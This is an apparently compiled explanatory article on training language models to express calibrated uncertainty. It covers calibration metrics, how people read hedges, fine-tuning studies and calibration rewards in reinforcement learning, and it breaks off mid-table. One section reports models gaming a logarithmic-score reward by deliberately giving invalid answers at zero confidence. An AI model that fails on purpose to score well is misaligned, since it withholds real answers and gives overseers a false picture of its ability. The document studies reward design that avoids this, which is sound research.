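# Training language models to express calibrated uncertainty, and the limits of learned hedging

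## What calibration and hedging mean

Machine-learning research on training language models to express calibrated uncertainty concerns the words a model attaches to its answers, such as "I think", "about 70% sure" or "I don't know". A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and they answer fluently whether or not the answer is right. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) recall the US lawyer who drew professional sanctions for submitting court cases that ChatGPT had made up.

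Researchers in this area want answers marked "probably" to be right about as often as the word suggests. Wording matters because it is usually the only available sign of a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users and the software that acts on a model's output see the text and not the probabilities behind it.

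### How developers train a model

In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text and have it predict each next token (a word or part of a word). When the model gives the actual next token a low probability, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise that probability. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of information but only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example from the base model Llama 3.1 405B. After the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model wrote George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

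Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a much smaller, curated set of questions with example answers, until the model answers questions instead of just continuing their text. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as eliciting and formatting abilities that pretraining already produced, more than adding new ones. If the example answers contain hedges, the model learns them like any other phrasing.

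Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores instead of examples to imitate. People compare answers and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score applies to the whole answer, including its tone. Lambert credits this stage with much of the warm and engaging manner of current chatbots, but warns that the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so optimizing too hard for its score can make the answers worse.

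Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's answers with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, instead of a reward model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers use it for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and code. A check that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't measure how confident they sounded.

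### Three places to find confidence

A model's confidence in an answer can refer to several different measurements, and mixing them up causes much confusion in the literature.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use its output probabilities. The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers always come out low on this measure, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is about 0.71. But one answer can have many wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and its probability is split among them. Outsiders also can't see these probabilities for many commercial models.

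Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the wording problem. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. This works on any model that can be sampled repeatedly, but it multiplies the computation needed for each question.

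The third measurement is stated confidence, which the model expresses in its own words as a number ("80% sure") or a hedge ("probably"). The other two measurements estimate intrinsic confidence, meaning how strongly the model favours one answer over its rivals. Stated and intrinsic confidence can differ. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term faithful uncertainty for the case where they match on each answer. A faithful model can still be wrong, because stating a false answer firmly is faithful if all 50 samples agree on it.

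### Calibration and discrimination in one example

A model is calibrated if, of all the answers it gives at confidence p, a fraction p are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single one, and a calibrated model can still be no help on any particular question.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right. It assigns 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model C gives the same answers as B but adds 0.1 to each of B's confidences.

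| Model | Confidence given | Right at that confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 on 50, 0.3 on 50 | 45 of 50, 15 of 50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 1.0 on 50, 0.4 on 50 | 45 of 50, 15 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration directly. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and each bin's gap is the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size. A and B have no gap in any bin, so both score 0. C's confidence is 0.1 too high in both bins, so it scores 0.10.

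ECE can change a lot with the choice of bins. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 confidence to 50 answers and 0.3 to another 50, and gets 30 right in each group. With a separate bin for each group, its ECE is 0.3. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0.

Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, there are 2,400 pairs. For B, the right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs and ties in 750, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81. For A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. C has the same AUROC as B because adding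 a constant doesn't change the ranking.

So A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's hedges help a reader. Someone with time to check 50 answers could check B's low-confidence half and catch 35 of the 40 errors. Checking 50 of A's answers at random would catch about 20.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. B has a lower, and so better, score because its confidences are closer to the outcomes. C's inflated confidence adds 0.01 to its score.

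The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best (lowest) expected score. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property, including the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. Under that rule, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.48 and stating 1.0 gives only 0.40, so the model scores better by overstating its confidence.

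The pretraining penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, is also a proper scoring rule. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain base models' calibration. A model that put 70% on answers that were right 60% of the time could reduce its penalty by lowering the 70%, and they argue that long pretraining tends to make such easy improvements.

Researchers disagree about which property deserves more attention. Yona and colleagues want evaluations to put discrimination ahead of calibration, because averages like ECE hide how much the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider a ranking less useful in deployment than confidence scores that match actual accuracy. The example gives at least one reason to favour discrimination. Subtracting 0.1 from C's scores repairs them, but no relabelling of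 A's identical scores can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

A model's calibration and its ability to separate right from wrong answers can rank differently depending on how its confidence is measured. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions. The model's unprompted wording had an ECE of 0.48 and an AUROC of 0.76. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 gave 0.29 and 0.81. A measure based on agreement in meaning among repeated samples gave 0.26 and 0.73, so it was the best calibrated of the three but the worst at separating right from wrong. Studies that compare these measures contradict one another. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that this is partly because the way researchers set up the measurement can change which one scores best, even when the answers are the same.

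### What hedging words mean to readers

All of these metrics need a number, so a hedge like "probably" has to be converted into one, and people disagree about which number it should be. Tao and colleagues paid online workers to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident a sentence sounded, regardless of whether it was true. Five of them rated "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" at 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65. Even an unhedged statement that two people first met in South Carolina got ratings from 70 to 85. The full dataset probably understates the disagreement, because the researchers removed ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for each intended level of confidence, which cut 50,000 ratings to 12,762. They concede that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% or as 70%.

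Psychologists found long before chatbots that people interpret probability words differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, notes that "likely" may mean at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. Each person tends to be fairly consistent, but people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common.

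Models and people also differ in the numbers they attach to probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 models gave for 11 such words with averages from 20 human studies. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers for most of the others. "Possible" averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

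While that experiment concerns how models interpret the words, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models use them, by scoring their hedges with a table of the values people assign to 115 phrases. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance, so a reader who trusted the ordinary meaning of the hedges would have been misled.

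Anyone who trains a model to hedge, or grades its hedges, therefore has to choose how to convert words to numbers, and the conversion adds error. When Tao and colleagues used GPT-5 for this, its ratings were typically off from the average human rating by about 14 points out of 100. A small model they trained for the task was off by about 7 points.

### Hedging and abstaining

A hedge lowers the stated certainty of an answer, while an abstention, usually "I don't know", gives no answer. Under the grading instructions that Tao and colleagues used for SimpleQA, hedging does not affect the grade. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a response that names Malia and Sasha but expresses uncertainty counts as correct, and a heavily hedged response that suggests a child named James counts as incorrect. "I don't know" falls into a separate category, "not attempted".

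The line between a refusal and an uncertain answer is less obvious to ordinary readers. The workers were told to score a refusal to answer as 0 confidence, yet five of them rated "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance" between 25 and 45.

If Model B abstained on the half of the questions where its confidence is low, its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 60% to 90%, but it would withhold 15 right answers along with 35 wrong ones. If it hedged those answers instead, readers would see all 50 and could decide how to use them. Yona and colleagues call hedging a third path, beside answering flatly and abstaining. It works only if the model hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong, which Model A doesn't do because it hedges every answer equally.

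### Four views of what training can achieve

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into self-knowledge, a model's ability to recognise what it does and does not know, and self-expression, its ability to put what it knows into words. Researchers disagree about which of these is the obstacle and whether training on hedges affects either.

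- On one view, a usable signal of uncertainty already exists inside the model, and training can teach the model to put it into words.
- Another view puts the blame on graders: people, reward models and benchmarks favour confident answers, so training against their scores removes hedges that the model would otherwise produce.
- A more pessimistic view holds that hedges can be only as informative as the model's internal separation of right answers from wrong ones, which is limited.
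- The most sceptical view is that a learned hedge may be a style set off by features of the question, such as a rare name, and no report of the model's own state.

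## The view that a model's uncertainty can be taught by example

The evidence that pretrained models hold a usable signal of uncertainty is stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning can teach them to express it in words, partly because several of the best-known experiments extracted confidence as a number and never had the model write a hedge.

### Confidence in base models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues looked for this information in base models from Anthropic, the largest of which had 52 billion weights.

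Their simplest method needs no fine-tuning. The model answers a question, then receives a second prompt containing the question and its own answer, and chooses whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability it assigns to (A). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly sat near 50%. Twenty worked examples improved the calibration a good deal. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

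A second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, estimated without a proposed answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They added a numerical output to the model and fine-tuned the model to predict the label. The training penalty is a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction for that question is 20/30, or about 0.67.

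On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although training had used only questions without added context. Extra text alone can't explain the increase, because hints from unrelated problems lowered P(IK) in a similar test on maths problems.

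P(IK) carried over only partly to other kinds of task. The table gives AUROC and then Brier score for the largest model.

| Task | Fine-tuned on trivia only | Fine-tuned on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
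| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its confidence was at the wrong level. Adding arithmetic to the training cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On story completion, the model gave low confidence to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would get from a constant 50%. Most of the miscalibration on new tasks was underconfidence, but the broader training produced overconfidence on the maths word problems, which neither version had trained on.

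P(IK) comes from an added output, not from text the model writes. Kadavath and colleagues tried asking for a written percentage, but set the idea aside after early experiments showed no major gains.

### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to state calibrated confidence in writing, at least on arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, to follow each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 61%".

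In "Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans took their training data from addition and subtraction problems, which they divided into types by operation, number of digits and number format. They had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type and labelled every answer with its accuracy on that type. If GPT-3 got 61 of the 100 right, all 100 answers got the label 61%, including the 39 wrong ones. This method is crude. They concede that it could give low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

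They tested the model on two other sets of problems. One, Multi-answer, has questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". These were much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on the training problems, so it had to raise its confidence to be well calibrated. The other set, Multiply-divide, was somewhat harder than the training problems.

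On Multi-answer, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, much better than the probability GPT-3 gave to its own answer (0.374) or a constant confidence chosen on the training set (0.341), though it was still underconfident. On Multiply-divide, stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse than the answer probability (0.104), which required no training. Lin and colleagues describe stated confidence as generalizing reasonably well to both sets, which seems generous for Multiply-divide.

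They also checked whether GPT-3 had merely learned a rule of thumb, such as low confidence for big numbers. They fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format, and compared it with GPT-3's stated confidence. Stated confidence scored 0.290 on Multi-answer and 0.127 on Multiply-divide in this comparison, though the paper gives different scores for it in the other comparison. The statistical model scored 0.297 and 0.177, so the gap is clear on Multiply-divide but tiny on Multi-answer.

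A test without fine-tuning gives better evidence that the model already had the information. With 50 labelled examples in its prompt, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning on thousands. Fifty examples cover very little of the range of tasks and difficulty levels, so the model probably didn't learn from them which problems it tends to get wrong. More plausibly, they led it to use something it had learned in pretraining. The test was a little easier than real use, because the researchers averaged over the model's five most likely next tokens instead of taking the number it would have written.

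In a version that used words instead of numbers, the labels "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest" worked slightly worse than five arbitrary names, including "john" and "sam". So the ordinary meanings of the words didn't help. The model learned to use each label as the people who built the training data had defined it.

### Why copying a demonstrator fails

Both research groups took their labels from the model's own record of right and wrong answers. In an April 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman explained what goes wrong with a simpler method, training on example answers by knowledgeable people who hedge wherever they feel unsure. UC Berkeley's *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* includes audio of the talk.

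The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his example. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the answer "Solo", written by someone who knew it. Training raises the probability of "Solo" after that question whether or not the film appeared in the model's pretraining data.

If the answer appeared in the model's earlier training data, the demonstration gives the model practice in giving an answer it already has. If not, the model has no stored link between the question and the answer, but training can still reduce the loss by making a short, confident film title more likely after similar questions. The model then gives titles it has no basis for when asked about other obscure films. Conversely, a demonstrator who writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered trains it to withhold the answer.

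Suppose a demonstrator knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and writes "I don't know" for the other 10, while the model can reliably answer only 60. If the model learns to abstain as often as the demonstrator, it will answer about 90 questions, and at least 30 of those answers will be guesses. If the demonstrator instead knows only 40 answers, the model will learn to abstain on about 60 questions, including at least 20 that it could have answered reliably.

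Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) restated the argument in writing and applied it to the common practice of training small models on the output of larger ones. The small model learns to assert facts that only the large model had, and it may learn to abstain on questions that it could answer but the large model could not.

Commenters on Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can store the new fact, so the model need not learn to make things up. Goldberg allows for this. Memorizing one answer does no harm, but fine-tuning is meant to produce behaviour that generalizes, and training on answers the model didn't know teaches it to make things up in general. The second objection was that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than before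 it, and less than the models trained with RLHF. Another commenter replied that the advantage over RLHF held only for the largest model. Goldberg's argument shows how fine-tuning could teach a model to invent answers, but not how often it does.

If the argument is right, hedging labels have to depend on the model. One model should learn to answer "Solo" and another to say it doesn't know, and hedges written for one will teach the other to hedge on the wrong questions. Goldberg thought supervised training could not tailor labels this way, because "we don't know what the model knows", and concluded that reinforcement learning was necessary. But Kadavath and colleagues had already estimated what a model knows by sampling 30 answers and counting the right ones. Schulman's position was closer to theirs. He thought examples could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but left it to reinforcement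 learning to teach when.

### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that examples can also teach a model when to hedge. Like Schulman, they consider a fine-tuning set with some questions that the pretrained model can't answer. The model can't match these questions to their individual answers, but it can learn what kind of answer they usually have and make what they call a "blind guess". In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess with the lowest total penalty is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. If 30% of those examples say "I don't know", the best guess gives that reply a 30% probability. They hypothesize that the model falls back on the same guess when it later gets an unfamiliar question.

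They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In one version of the training data, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were half B and half C. The models trained on each version both favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers shifted towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C.

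The experiment on hedging used TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, the researchers sampled 12 answers from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three versions:

- The first learned the true answer to every question. On unfamiliar test questions it mostly gave wrong answers.
- The second learned the true answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones. It answered familiar test questions mostly correctly and said "I don't know" more and more as they became less familiar.
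- The third learned from just as many "I don't know" labels, but with no connection to familiarity. It abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

The third version is the important control. It was trained on as many examples of "I don't know" as the second and learned the phrase, but not when to use it. The second version's abstentions were useful because its labels matched the model's own failures. This is the most direct evidence that supervised examples can do what Schulman expected only reinforcement learning to do, though it concerns a flat "I don't know" on short trivia questions. Kang and colleagues note that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar, and a hedge would be more useful than an abstention for those.

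The result also suggests why a model might hedge in some contexts and not in others. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer "I don't know" to trivia questions it is unfamiliar with, but leaves the biographies in the training data complete and confident. If the model can tell the two kinds of request apart, it should abstain on obscure trivia and still invent details about obscure people. The experiments didn't test this directly, since the test questions always came from the same source as the training questions.

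Rewards can also shape how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. In one experiment, the model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when abstaining scored 0. If abstaining scores 0, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected reward of 2q − 3(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.6, so a model that can only guess does better to abstain.

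Long answers are harder to relabel. A biography mixes details the model has learned with details it hasn't, and a suitable training example can include only the first kind. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for these answers, with a reward model that scored the facts in each one, and found that reward models also make blind guesses. One reward model was trained on text from GPT-3.5, a stronger OpenAI model, with high scores on claims the reward model had no way to check. It later overrated unfamiliar claims. Another was trained on text from Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model it was built on, with mostly low scores on such claims, and it did not overrate them.

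| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| With the GPT-3.5-based reward model | 53% | 54% |
| With the Llama-based reward model | 64% | 80% |

Much of the gain came from leaving out details. When asked about the puppet show "Sam and Friends", the supervised model invented a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy, while the model trained with the Llama-based reward described the show in one line as short films featuring puppets. The shorter answer is safer, but it doesn't show readers which parts the model was unsure about.

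### A thousand graded answers, and another model's errors

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, asked how much training a confidence estimate needs. They took six open models, collected each model's answers to questions from 16 existing datasets, graded them right or wrong, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict the grade. They tested on MMLU with the answer choices removed, so the model had to produce its own answer.

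Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked better than prompting the model for its confidence, and almost as well as training on 20,000. Prompting alone gave poor calibration that did not improve in stronger models. Kadavath and colleagues also got poor calibration from P(True) without worked examples in the prompt, so their findings don't necessarily contradict these results.

Training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state without changing its weights, was enough for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended questions required adjusting the model itself. This is a problem for the claim that the model already contains usable uncertainty, because a probe should be able to find information that is already there. However, the probe was small and read only the last layer of the network, so the information could have been elsewhere or in a form too complicated for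 the probe to use.

Kapoor and colleagues also investigated what the estimators had learned. They give the example of a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English but has a record of Alice's mistakes in each language can predict how likely she is to go wrong just by recognizing which language she is speaking. An estimator could do the same with topics, without judging any answer. To test this, they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones and kept the original grades, so that only the questions could help to predict the grade. This estimator did about as well as a probe and clearly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. So the estimators learned partly to recognize which questions tend to go wrong, but they also used the answer itself.

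Neither part has to be self-knowledge. An estimator built on Mistral 7B predicted the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than one built on LLaMA-2 7B did. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, came from an unrelated model and did about as well as a probe of the answering model's internal state. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the estimates are probably not specific to a model. One good estimator can therefore serve many models, including commercial ones whose weights are secret.

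Kadavath and colleagues found slight evidence that a model's predictions of whether it knows an answer depend partly on its own knowledge. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only B got right. B's averages were 48% on questions that only B got right and 41% on questions that only A got right. They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own successes better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's successes equally well.

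The two sets of results are compatible. A and B were about equally capable, which makes it easier to detect a small advantage from a model's private information about itself. Mistral, however, may have been better than LLaMA-2 at judging trivia and exam answers. If so, its greater knowledge could outweigh any information that LLaMA-2 had about itself. Most of the signal in both studies would then be about which questions are hard and which answers are plausible, and only a little would be about the particular model. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants reliable hedges, but it does matter for the claim that training lets a model report its own uncertainty.

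In practice, these estimators also don't produce the hedges a reader would see. The fine-tuned copy that estimates confidence outputs a probability, and its weights are separate from those of the model that answers. Kapoor and colleagues aim, in future work, for a single model that both answers and estimates its confidence.

### Training a model on its own right and wrong answers

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, use the same model to answer questions and to judge whether it knows the answers. They ask it a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, ask it to reply yes or no to whether it knows the answer. Separating the conversations prevents the model from basing the second reply on the answer it has just written.

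Their method trains the model on its own successes and failures, without example answers to imitate. It makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and tests every copy on both questions. A copy earns 2 points for a right answer with "yes", 1 for a right answer with "no", 1 for a wrong answer with "no", and 0 for a wrong answer with "yes". The method then shifts the original weights towards the changes that scored best, and repeats. It gives points for right answers because a model rewarded only for accurate self-reports could get full marks by answering everything wrong and always saying "no".

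Counting how often the yes-or-no replies are accurate can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from late 2025, answered 93% of the questions correctly and claimed to know 96%, so its replies were accurate 91% of the time even though it hardly ever said "no". Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from psychology called d′ (d-prime). It compares how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right (the hit rate, H) and to questions it gets wrong (the false-alarm rate, F):

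d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that answers "yes" equally often in both cases scores 0, however confident it is. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 scored 0.94, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

Training raised d′ in all five small open models tested. The largest gain was in Google's Gemma3 4B, from 0.04 to 0.92. Qwen2.5 3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 0.29 to 1.02, above all three commercial models. The published figures imply that, before training, Qwen claimed to know 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, it claimed to know 71% and 31%. This is a real improvement in discrimination, but the model still got wrong 30% of the questions it claimed to know.

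Park and colleagues report that the gains extended to other question sets and languages, although the training used only English trivia. They also tested new knowledge by fine-tuning the model on invented facts before the self-report training. After the self-report training, the model was better at recognizing which of those facts it knew, though it hadn't practised on questions about them. The researchers argue that the model therefore can't be relying simply on how familiar a question looks.

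It is the best evidence so far that this kind of training improves a model's reports about its own knowledge. But the reports are still "yes" or "no" answers to a direct question about short trivia answers. Ordinary conversation is much harder because the model has to hedge without being asked and choose which part of a long answer to hedge.

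## Rewarding calibrated confidence in reinforcement learning

Park and colleagues' scoring scheme can only teach a model to tell whether an answer is more or less than 50% likely to be right. If an answer has probability p of being right, claiming to know it earns 2p points on average and denying it earns 1, so claiming to know is better whenever p is above one half. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating p itself.

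In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) changed the RLVR reward to encourage calibrated confidence. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as high as a careful solution, and a wrong answer gets the same reward as "I don't know". "So the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure," Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a news article from the researchers' university. Several 2026 papers build on the 2025 paper's method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), or compare new methods with it.

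### The RLCR reward

Under RLCR, the model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, describes what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for that one answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

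p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, honest confidence (q = p) maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². At p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. That earns 0, which is less than the expected reward of p² for any answer with some chance of being right. The likelier answer also has a higher expected reward, up to 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, against 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states calibrated confidence. Their proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce this behaviour.

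### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule can make a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than an honest one. The logarithmic score, for example, adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. For any given answer, the expected reward is still highest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. But at p = 0.3, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

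In general, at any stated confidence q, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the bonus for being right. With the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds the bonus of 1. With the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as q approaches 0.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy task. They showed a model up to five draws from a random process with five possible outcomes and asked it to predict the next draw. The model could also give an invalid answer, −1, with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. This failure did not occur when they used the logarithmic score on real questions, where accuracy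 was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% under the Brier score.

It can occur on real questions, though. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that come with source paragraphs, some of which they had randomly removed. The table shows the model's accuracy under five reward functions.

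| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Logarithmic score at about a fifth of the weight | 63% | 42% | 21% |

The losses are proportionally largest on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. With the full logarithmic score, deliberate failure earns a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. With the doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 50%. On a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy under both rewards fell to almost zero. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score lowers the threshold to about 0.5%, where it hardly matters.

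Tan and colleagues also identified all the rewards under which a model never gains by failing deliberately, including schemes built from benchmark-style penalties for errors. Some of these rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Models trained with them were mostly biased in the expected direction, so a developer who considers overconfidence the worse error can choose a reward that penalizes it more.

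### Results on trained and untrained tasks

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question, which included both, one or neither of the necessary two, so some questions were much harder than others. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not trained on, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

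| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR with a classifier (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
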